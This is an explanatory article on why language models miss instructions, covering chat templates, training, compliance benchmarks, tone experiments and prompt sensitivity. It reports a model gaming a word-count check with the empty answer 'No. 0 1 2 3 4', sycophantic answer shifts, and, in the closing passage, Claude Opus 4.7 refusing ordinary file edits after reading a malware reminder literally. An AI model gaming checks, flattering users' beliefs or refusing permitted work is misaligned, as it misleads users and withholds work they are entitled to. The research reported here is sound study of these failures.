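# Why Language Models Do Not Always Do What They Are Asked: Wording, Negation, Conflicting Instructions and Sycophancy

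## What happens when a request reaches a language model

A language model is a program that predicts what text is likely to follow a given passage. The assistants most people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on instruction-tuned models, which are language models that developers have trained further to answer requests. These models usually do what people ask, but they also fail in ways that puzzle users who have asked clearly and politely. A model may change its answer because a user reworded a question without changing its meaning. It may mention something the user told it to leave out, follow one of two conflicting instructions without pointing out the conflict, or drop a correct answer because the user objects. Knowing what form a request has when it reaches the model, and how training made the model respond to it, helps explain these failures.

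### From typed words to the next token

Suppose a user pastes in a report and types "Please summarize this report and don't mention the price." A program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own number, and the model receives only these numbers. A common word such as "please" usually takes one token, many tokenizers cut "don't" in two, and a rare surname may take four or five.

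Before that happens, other software puts the message into a chat template, a fixed text format that joins all messages of a conversation into one input. Each message has a role, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how developers train these models, lists the three traditional ones. The system message comes first and usually holds instructions from the company that deploys the model. User messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's own replies. The template marks where each message starts and who wrote it. For the request above, the input might consist of a marker that opens the system message, the company's instructions, a marker that opens the user's message, the report and the request, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's message, with nothing after it.

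Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens" and that a chat model only continues it. A developer who wants an answer in JSON, a data format, can therefore write the first few characters of the reply, and the model will continue from there as though it had written them itself.

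The markers are tokens too, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as delimiters that the model learns to parse. The choice of markers is arbitrary. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B started from the same base model but use different markers, and according to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

From the whole sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one (either the likeliest, or one at random with likelier tokens coming up more often), adds it to the end, and the model computes again. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end of its reply. For an input x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

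p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

so each token depends on the input and on everything in the reply so far. If a reply has already got as far as "The pump, which sells for", a price is probably the likeliest continuation, whatever the user asked.

"Please", "don't", "price" and twenty pages of report therefore all enter in the same way, as tokens in one sequence. No separate component of the model stores "don't mention the price" as a rule, and none compares the reply with it. The instruction works only to the extent that its tokens make words about the price less likely at each step, and they do so through the same computation in which the report's own talk of the price makes those words more likely. (This leaves open how the model represents the instruction internally, which is an empirical question.)

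A developer can add a filter outside the model, and commercial products do surround models with other software. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) note in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that GPT-5 came with a router that sends each request to a faster or a more deliberate model, which makes it hard to separate the model from the product. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can also go back over a draft, but those steps are more tokens in the same sequence.

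### How training turns a text predictor into an assistant

After its first stage of training, a language model is called a base model. It has learned to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, but has no particular tendency to respond to a user's request. In Lambert's example, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. Users of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, got around this by typing several worked examples and letting the model extend the pattern. Afridi and colleagues describe the change that followed as a move from showing the model a pattern to telling an assistant what you want. They also list prompt sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when a user rewords a request, among the limitations that persisted in every generation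 up to GPT-5.

Most of that change comes from supervised examples. People or other models write requests with good replies, and developers put each pair into the chat template and train the model to predict only the reply. InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 such examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other models. The model learns from these examples, rather than from a definition of obedience, that text after the assistant marker tends to be a fitting response to the text before it.

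Preference training comes next. People compare replies, or a model of people's judgments scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of reply that rates higher. Lambert regards this stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. People can also prefer a reply because it agrees with them, so preference training is a leading suspected cause of models agreeing too readily.

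The newest stage uses rewards from automatic checks. The model produces many replies to a problem, a program tests each one (for example, whether a sum is right or whether there are exactly three bullet points), and training reinforces the replies that pass. Laboratories now often repeat and mix these stages. In several recent recipes, they first train specialist models and then teach one final model to imitate all of them.

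All of this training makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of responses that the examples, the raters and the programs favored. Lambert writes that modern models follow the chat format with "perfect consistency", which is plausible because every training example has that format. Models get far less practice at following any one instruction.

### Literal compliance, intended meaning and truth

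Someone who complains that a model got a request wrong may mean that the reply did not follow the literal words, did not do what the user intended, or was not true.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report without the price, and the report describes a trial in which a $40,000 pump cut a town's water loss by a third. The reply "This is a report about a pump" is true and meets the literal request, but it is useless. "The $40,000 pump cut water loss by a third" is true and much more informative, but it breaks the instruction, and it defeats the user's purpose if the summary was going to a customer. "The pump cut water loss by half" follows the instruction but is false. Breaking the literal instruction can also be harmless, since a user who asks for one sentence to put in a text message may be happy with two very short ones.

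Doing what a person means usually requires accuracy, since someone who asks for a summary wants it to be correct. An exception is when a novelist asks for a character's confidently wrong explanation of the tides.

Researchers usually measure instruction-following failure against the literal words of a request, and sometimes against its intended meaning. Sycophancy is mainly a failure of truthfulness, in which the model shifts its answer toward what the user believes or wants to hear when the evidence doesn't justify the shift. If the user had added "I seem to remember it was half", a reply that gave half would be sycophantic but would still comply with the whole request, so a compliance score would not detect the problem.

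The literal wording of a real request can conflict with what the user means. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models write a decent recipe and break the rule, while models trained on automatic checks tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe. It is not obvious which the user would want. Other requests are impossible to satisfy as worded. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConInstruct*, asked for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten. GPT-4o simply wrote an email. Claude 3.5 Sonnet pointed out the contradiction and asked which version the user wanted, so the user had no email yet but could get the right one by answering.

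### How researchers score compliance

The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of replies that satisfy an instruction. A person, another model or a program checks whether each reply does.

People can judge whether a summary serves its purpose if they know the purpose. But in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) objected that human rating is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that an instruction such as "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. They proposed IFEval, which became the standard test for some years. Its 541 prompts are built from 25 types of instruction that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words, using no commas or avoiding certain keywords. GPT-4 followed 83.57% of the individual instructions, but it followed every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts. The second figure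 is lower because missing one instruction fails the whole prompt.

Even these simple checks sometimes give the wrong result. If the user asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, an exact match fails because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which removes bold formatting, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and accepts the reply if any version passes. The loose score accepts the bold postscript, but it can also accept a reply that was over the word limit until the program deleted a line. Checks on meaning are less reliable. A program that looked for "price" or a dollar sign in the pump summary would wrongly pass "it costs about as much as a new car" and wrongly fail "the town had paid a high price in flood damage."

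This method cannot handle some instructions, or can barely handle them. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) discusses instructions about process. If a user tells a model to read each file individually, the finished text does not show whether the model did. *IFHierBench* (2026) covers rules that apply to only one part of a reply, because earlier tests had applied every check to the whole reply.

A larger problem is that a program can confirm that a reply meets a constraint even when the reply doesn't answer the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantial explanation when asked a question plainly. When they also required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, it returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which the program gave full marks. Three model judges rated how well each reply answered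 the question on a scale of 1 to 10. The plain answer averaged 9.33 and the constrained one 2.00.

Training on such checks can make this worse. Across five small-model set-ups, it raised the average constraint score from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100 but lowered the average quality rating from 4.51 to 2.96. Part of the drop in quality probably comes from complying with strange constraints that make a good answer impossible. But quality also fell, by 1.26 points on average, on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before the extra training, so the constraints cannot explain the whole drop.

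Model judges can assess tone, audience and helpfulness, but the score depends on which model is judging. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three models grade identical replies. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 models tested, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of individual items, but much of that agreement would be expected by chance because about 90% of items pass. Corrected for chance, agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All three judges ranked the models in almost the same order, so a judge's ranking deserves more trust than its percentages or its verdict on a single reply.

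Many recent tests combine scoring methods. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests the instruction hierarchy, which is the ranking of whose instructions should take priority when they conflict. It uses programs to score responses where possible and model judges for the rest.

### Current benchmarks and where the best models stand

IFEval no longer distinguishes between strong models. Pyatkin and colleagues report that by 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters, tiny by current standards, were scoring above 80% on it. They suspected that developers had trained on its 25 instruction types, so they built IFBench, with 58 new ones, to test this. One new instruction is to write two statements for every question in the response. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which is good evidence that models had learned the familiar constraints better than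 the general skill of following instructions.

IFBench also became outdated quickly. On May 11, 2026, Ai2 (2026), the institute that created it, published an interview in which an employee of the testing company Artificial Analysis said it had held up unusually well. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its overall index of model ability, saying that it no longer separated the leading models well enough. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%, for xAI's Grok 4.3. None of the nine tests listed for the current index in the company's *AI Model Evaluations* is devoted to instruction following.

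In May, the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6% on IFBench, even though Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of the overall index. Ai2 attributed the mismatch to what laboratories choose to train for. Results from Yoon and colleagues suggest another possible factor, because in their tests the frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers.

ComplexIF, which Xu and colleagues published in November 2026, is the newest of these tests and much harder. Each of its 1,245 tasks spreads up to three constraints over a conversation, and a program checks whether the final reply satisfies all of them. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The test includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight attempts, so all of them are possible. The 14 models are not the latest. They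 include Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 by June.

A second set of 1,471 tasks covers requests users make more often, such as keeping to a tone or staying within a topic, and relies mostly on models to judge the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, possibly in part because it wrote the tasks and the set kept only those it could solve. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements in this set, compared with 37.5% of the program-checked constraints, which often demand details such as a keyword at an exact position. But tasks averaged 6.8 requirements each, and only 53.0% to 76.5% of replies, depending on the model, met all of them.

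## Polite, rude and reworded requests

People are rarely polite to language models. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations with AI. Users gave terse, unsoftened commands in 81.5% of them, were polite in 5.6%, for example by writing "please" or "thank you", and were rude in 0.9%. Researchers have tested several times whether politeness gets better results. Their findings conflict, partly because some of the experiments were too small to support the effects reported.

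### Tone and correct answers

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the politeness of prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese in *Should We Respect LLMs?* and concluded that impolite prompts often made performance worse, but very polite ones did not reliably improve it. Their rudest prompt, which included "Answer this question you scumbag!", lowered the scores of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on multiple-choice questions. But Dobariya and Kumar (2025) note in *Mind Your Tone* that GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the rudest of the eight prompts (76.5%) than with the politest (75.8%). GPT-4's lowest score (73.9%) and highest score (79.1%) came from two prompts next to each other on the politeness scale, so the differences probably had little to do with politeness.

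In Dobariya and Kumar's own experiment, by contrast, GPT-4o was more accurate with very rude prompts than with very polite ones. They had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, and put a short phrase in front of each. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the questions correctly with very polite prompts, 82.2% with neutral ones and 84.8% with very rude ones.

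Each of the 50 questions is worth two percentage points, so the difference between very polite and very rude prompts is only two questions. Dobariya and Kumar still found it highly statistically significant. They ran every version ten times and compared the ten pairs of scores using a t-test, which estimates how easily chance could produce a difference.

The ten runs all used the same 50 questions, and GPT-4o answered them almost identically each time. (Its ten very polite scores all fell between 80% and 82%.) Suppose that "You poor creature" happens to make GPT-4o correct its answers to two borderline questions. The rude version will then score four points higher in every run, and the difference will look more significant the more often the researchers repeat the test, even though it still comes from only two questions. The repeated runs show that GPT-4o would probably answer these 50 questions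 the same way again, but they provide very little evidence about whether rudeness would help on 50 others.

To tell whether a result applies to other questions, researchers have to count questions instead of runs. If two questions change from wrong to right and none change the other way, the evidence is weak, because two coin tosses match half the time. Even if every change favors the same tone, at least six questions must change for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level (2 × ½⁶ is about 3%, while 2 × ½⁵ is about 6%). Six questions out of 50 is a gap of 12 points, three times the gap that Dobariya and Kumar found.

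Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated the test in February 2026, in a longer paper also titled *Mind Your Tone*, and the gap nearly vanished. On the same 50 questions, GPT-4o now scored 82.2% when the prompt was very polite and 82.6% when it was very rude. The neutral version, previously in the middle, scored lowest, at 80.4%. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, but the gap would also be likely to shrink if the first result was mostly noise.

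The longer paper added a better test, with 570 questions, ten from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. It also added flattering and threatening tones. The flattering prompts told the model that it was never wrong, and the threatening ones included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

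| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best and worst tones differ by at most about two percentage points, or a dozen questions. Dobariya and Kumar report that these differences are also significant, but again from tests that count runs. The effects on the other two models are harder to dismiss. GPT-5-nano got about 63 fewer questions right when the prompt was threatening than when it was neutral, far too many to be explained by a few borderline questions. The same model had scored over 99% in every tone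 on the original 50 questions, so an effect could not have shown up there.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so Dobariya and Kumar rightly tested it question by question. Compared with neutral wording, flattery lowered its score by 10.4 points, threats by 6.7 and extreme rudeness by 3.9, all significant differences. Ordinary politeness and ordinary rudeness made no significant difference. Writing "please" therefore matters little, but several sentences of praise or threats can make a small model perform noticeably worse.

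The reason is unclear. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone changes how a model reasons, but they call this speculative. The flattering and threatening phrases were also much longer than the others and had nothing to do with the question, so some of the damage may come from the irrelevant text rather than its tone.

*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested phrases from the 2025 experiment on 1,446 exam questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. It calculated margins of error across questions. Only four of the 54 comparisons between tones were statistically significant, and the paper did not correct for the number of comparisons. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce two or three. Three of the four favored a neutral prompt over a very rude one, by 1.9 to 3.2 points, and the fourth favored a neutral prompt over a very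 polite one. All four were in philosophy or law.

The very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved them, usually by a point or two. Rudeness may therefore hurt performance slightly, which is the opposite of what the 50-question test found. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, most differences were again too small to distinguish from zero.

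### Tone, style and length

Tone might affect how well a model writes even if it rarely changes whether an answer is correct. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Universal Courtesy* with PLUM, a set of 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Each prompt was friendly, apologetic, challenging, condescending or a bare command. "Explain quantum entanglement" is a bare command, and the challenging version begins "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" Five models produced 22,500 replies by answering every prompt three times: once with no earlier conversation, once after polite messages and once after impolite ones.

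The best tone depended on the language. In English, bare commands scored highest when averaged over the five models (0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1) and friendly requests scored lowest (0.60). Apologetic prompts did best in Hindi, and in Spanish challenging prompts did best for all five models. Mehta and colleagues say that politeness can improve quality by up to 11%, but the largest such effect in English comes from the earlier conversation rather than the request itself. Llama 3 scored 0.639 after polite messages and 0.578 after impolite ones.

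These scores are hard to interpret. Each is the average of eight automatic measures, including grammar, ease of reading, the similarity of neighboring sentences and the absence of toxic language. None of them measures whether the reply is true, so a fluent and friendly explanation that gets quantum entanglement wrong could score well. The average can also change by a few hundredths because replies became shorter or used simpler words.

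Tone may also affect the length of the reply, which matters to companies because they usually pay by the token. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, reused the 570 questions and the four models but told the models to reason step by step before answering. They also wrote new opening phrases of similar length for the seven tones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 1,222 tokens on average after the neutral phrase and 2,195 after the polite one. GPT-4o wrote 223 tokens after the rude phrase and 291 after the flattering one.

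But the phrases differed in more than tone. The rude one told the model "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the very rude one asked for an answer without "useless commentary". The neutral phrase asked for a single letter, and the polite one asked the model to evaluate the question carefully. Models may therefore have given shorter replies to the rude prompts only because they partly obeyed the request for brevity. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) had earlier found the opposite effect, with prompts without politeness drawing more than 14 extra tokens from GPT-4. At the price used in the paper, those tokens cost about 17 cents per thousand prompts.

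The accuracy figures from this experiment are more informative. GPT-5-nano, which had lost 11 points under threats, now scored 86.9% when threatened and 86.4% when asked neutrally. Each of the four models' accuracy differed by no more than three points between its best and worst tones. The new wording may have helped, since the threat was shorter and milder, but the more likely reason is that the models could now work through the question before answering.

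Reasoning did not remove every difference. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite got right after the neutral phrase and wrong after the rude one. In about 20 of them, it took a shortcut after the rude phrase and picked a plausible wrong option. On one physics question, it worked through the calculation in 10,358 tokens after the neutral phrase and got the right answer, but after the rude phrase it applied a standard formula in 435 tokens and got the wrong one. Again, this could be a response to the demand for brevity.

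### Correct answers and compliance

None of these experiments measures compliance, so they don't show whether a model is more likely to do what a polite user asks. All of them except PLUM measure correct answers. In the 50-question tests, for example, every prompt included an instruction to respond with only a letter and not to explain. If GPT-4o had written "The answer is B, because both parents carry the gene", it would have broken the instruction, but a program that looks for the letter could still have marked the answer correct. Dobariya and Kumar report only the share of correct answers. A brief search found no study that varies politeness and scores compliance with an instruction.

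The tone experiments are also limited because they mostly used small, cheap or older models, and none included a leading model from 2026.

*IH-Benchmark* tested the same system-message rule at three levels of strictness, each time with a user's message that contradicted it. On average, models followed the simplest version in 78.3% of cases and the second version, which explicitly rejected attempts to override the rule, in 93.2%. The third and strictest version did worse than the second, at 85.0%. Much of that drop came from particular models. Between the second and third versions, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen 3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%. Firmer wording helped up to a point, though the second version, unlike the first, also told the model what to do if the user objected.

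*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested the wording of the standing rules that programmers leave in a file for AI coding agents. Claude Opus 5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, followed 78.0% of rules phrased as direct instructions and 77.2% of those given with a reason, but only 64.2% of those phrased as conditions. This may be because the agent must also judge whether a conditional rule applies.

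Giving reasons for the rules did not help Claude Opus 5, and results for other models varied. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with direct instructions than with explanations, while gpt-oss-120b did better with explanations. Qwen3-Coder-Next followed fewer than 1.5% of the rules however the researchers phrased them.

### Measuring the effect of rewording

Tone is one thing that can change when a user rewords a request. Prompt sensitivity covers all such changes, as long as the meaning stays the same. Suppose a shop wants a model to sort 100 customer emails into complaints and other messages, and tries five ways of asking. (The numbers are invented.)

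| Wording | Emails sorted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Is this email a complaint? Answer yes or no. | 91 |
| Answer yes or no: is the customer complaining? | 89 |
| Does this email contain a complaint (yes/no)? | 88 |
| Decide whether the customer is complaining. Reply yes or no. | 85 |
| Yes or no, would you class this as a complaint? | 67 |

The mean score is 84, and the gap between the best score (91) and the worst (67) is 24 points. A shop would overestimate the model if it tried only the first wording, and would probably give up on the model if it tried only the last. Researchers usually report the mean with either this gap or the standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the mean.

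Comparing total scores can miss much of the model's sensitivity to wording. The first two wordings score 91 and 89, a difference of only 2. But if the 9 emails the model gets wrong with the first wording are all different from the 11 it gets wrong with the second, its answer depends on the wording for 20 emails, which matters to anyone who cares about a particular email.

Two studies from 2024, both reviewed in Sadrieh's master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), made prompt sensitivity a standard concern. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only formatting, such as capital letters, spacing and the symbols between parts of a prompt. They found that scores differed by up to 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues paraphrased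 the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models on them. They collected 6.5 million results and found that paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and which models performed best.

Larger models were not necessarily more consistent across prompts. Sadrieh cites work from the same year by Cao and colleagues, in which the scores of Llama 2 70B, the largest chat model in its family, varied slightly more across prompts than those of the smallest. The 70B model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt, about 45 percentage points lower than with its best.

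### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this variation comes from rigid scoring. Many older tests accepted an answer only in one exact form. Others compared the probabilities the model assigned to the listed options, without having it write an answer. If a change of wording leads a model to write "the second option" when the expected answer is "B", a rigid program marks a correct answer wrong.

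To test this, Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's scores under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90% across the prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When it wrote its answers freely and another model judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Model rankings also became steadier. Among the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from any two prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means an identical order. On mathematics problems, a program that could recognize equivalent expressions gave results almost as stable as the model judge's, so the problem was rigidity, not the use of a program.

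This is a strong objection to the most dramatic figures, but it doesn't show that wording makes no difference. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time. On the rest, about a quarter, at least one change of wording changed whether the answer was right. The share with the same verdict was 88% for one set of short factual questions and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. Hua and colleagues present 73% as a sign of stability. That may be reasonable for comparing average scores, since the gains and losses mostly cancel, but the figure is less reassuring for a user with one question.

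Sadrieh's results explain how both can be true. He compared the gap between the best and worst wording for a whole dataset (the global gap) with the average gap for a single example (the local gap), and calculated

share specific to the example = 1 − global gap ÷ local gap

If the same wording is always best and the same one always worst, the share is zero. In the shop's case, the global gap is 24 points. If 48 of the 100 emails get right answers with some wordings and wrong answers with others, the local gap is 48 points and the share is 50%. In Sadrieh's tests of four small and medium-sized models, the share averaged 54% and exceeded 70% on some tasks. Often no single wording was best, because one that worked for one example failed on another.

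He also points out that rigid scoring can hide a model's sensitivity to wording as well as exaggerate it. For example, a test might check only whether the model gives the right option a higher probability than the others. That test would show no change even if the model, when writing its own reply, followed the requested format after one wording and ignored it after another.

The best evidence that wording affects compliance comes from instructions for which strict scoring is appropriate. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, so no one had to judge whether an answer was close enough. In a comparison of nine models, 54.9% of replies had the right length when the instruction was "Answer using exactly N words". With "Your answer should consist of a total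 of exactly N words", 48.2% did, and with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", only 36.7% did.

"Avoid using any number of words other than N" scored lowest, at 33.8%, but its negative wording does not fully explain this, since the positive version that put the number at the end scored only 2.9 points higher. In a related test with eleven models, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction, despite its double negative. Length, word order and the position of the number all seem to matter, and Zhan and colleagues could not attribute the pattern to a single cause.

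In the eleven-model test, replies were off by 0.7 words on average with the plain instruction and by three with the "avoid" version, so the misses were not just one-word errors caused by a quirk in the counting. The test was limited because replies could not exceed 120 tokens and GPT-5.5 ran with reasoning switched off. A model that can draft an answer and count the words first might be less sensitive to the wording.

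Wording also changed which model looked best. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first of eleven with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N", while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the pairs of models that could be ranked under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. Benchmarks such as IFEval usually phrase each constraint in only one way, so they partly measure how well a model follows instructions phrased that way.

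A fair test of prompt sensitivity must use wordings that mean the same thing. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, argue that a new wording can redirect a task by drawing attention to different information. Asking a model to find the evidence for a claim and then judge it is different from asking it to look for contradictions, even if both prompts end with the same question, so a different answer may be reasonable. Requests for an exact word count mostly avoid this problem, because "exactly eight words" and "a total of exactly eight words" can hardly differ in meaning.

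### Why equivalent prompts can produce different answers

Language models do not treat paraphrases alike, even though they learn from text in which people put the same thought in many different ways. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why. A model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Liu and Chu treat the rest of the model as a function that takes this list and returns the log probability of a particular next token, such as the correct answer.

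Call the hidden states for two equivalent prompts h₀ and h₁. A Taylor expansion approximates a complicated function near one point by a simpler one. Keeping only the first term gives

log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where y is the next token and g is the gradient, which describes how quickly the log probability changes as each number in h₀ changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the product of two lists of this kind can never exceed the product of their lengths, so

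|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

to the same approximation. The right-hand side is an upper bound on how far the two answers can differ. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the hidden states are 2 apart, the log probabilities can differ by at most 0.2, which means that one prompt can make the token at most 1.2 times as likely as the other does. If the hidden states are 20 apart, the limit is a factor of more than seven.

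Liu and Chu measured both quantities in 11 models with up to four billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to stop the bound from rising. In an image classifier, by contrast, the layers mostly brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together. According to Liu and Chu, language models do not group equivalent prompts this way, so the answers need not agree.

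Some of Liu and Chu's other results fit this account. Within each family, models with a higher average bound also scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. Typing errors moved the hidden states further apart than odd spacing or punctuation did, probably because a typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Synonyms moved them least. When Liu and Chu forced the hidden states of two prompts to be equal at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the difference between the prompts.

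The argument has gaps, though. A high upper bound allows two answers to differ without making them differ. The approximation is reliable only when the hidden states are close together, but the account depends on them being far apart. Hidden states also tend to contain larger numbers in later layers, so part of the growing distance may be due to scale. Liu and Chu corrected for scale in their measurements of the image classifier but apparently not in those of the language models. Under almost any theory, making two hidden states equal should also make the answers more alike. The work is better at describing where in a model equivalent prompts separate than at explaining why training leaves them separate.

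### Training models to be less sensitive

One possible remedy is to train a model on many wordings of each task. Sadrieh tested this with two models of about a billion parameters or fewer and two with eight billion. He trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others, each with several human-written prompts. Simply shuffling all the wordings together gave the highest accuracy for three of the four models, but it did not reliably make their answers to individual questions more consistent.

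He traced part of the problem to how training combines different wordings of the same example. For each wording, training calculates how much to raise or lower each of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Different wordings often produce opposite changes. In the smaller Llama model, this happened for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the changes canceled about a fifth of their size.

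Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, aims to strengthen what the wordings have in common. It discards the smallest changes, finds the direction in which most wordings change each parameter, and averages only the changes in that direction. If three wordings change a parameter by +3, +2 and −1, ordinary averaging gives about +1.3, while Prompt-TIES ignores the −1 and gives +2.5.

On the two small models, this roughly halved the variation between wordings for individual examples. Qwen3 0.6B also became more accurate, but Llama 3.2 1B lost some accuracy compared with simpler training methods. On the larger models the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh had trained those with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. He suspects that the resulting changes are no longer aligned in a way that lets his method combine them. But he did not try full training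 on a large model or LoRA on a small one, so size could also be the reason. The larger models were also steadier to begin with, varying less than half as much as the best small ones.

Another method penalizes a model during training whenever two wordings lead to different output probabilities. It worked better than any other method on Llama 3.1 8B, but worse than ordinary training with a single wording on both Qwen models. No method came close to removing the effect of wording. The gap between the best and worst prompts for a dataset was still 34% to 57% of the average score, depending on the model.

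A model can also be consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined six questions on which the ordinary version of the small Llama model had been especially erratic. After training with Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. With the ordinary version, a user who suspected a mistake could have rephrased the question and perhaps got a different answer.

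## Unstated details and silent changes to a request

Even a well-worded request leaves out much of what the user wants. Someone who asks an assistant to book a table for Friday may not give a time or a price range, and will take it for granted that the restaurant should be open. A friend could fill in most of these details, but a language model has to infer them from the request, the conversation and any files or apps it can reach. It can go wrong by reading the words too literally or by replacing them with its own idea of what would be sensible.

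Correcting one error can produce the other. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes an example from April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. According to the release notes, the new model followed instructions more literally and would not silently extend an instruction from one item to another. Along with users' code, the model received a reminder about malware. The first two sentences of the reminder stated a condition that the third omitted. Opus 4.6 had assumed the condition still applied and edited ordinary files, but Opus 4.7 took the third sentence literally and refused to edit them.

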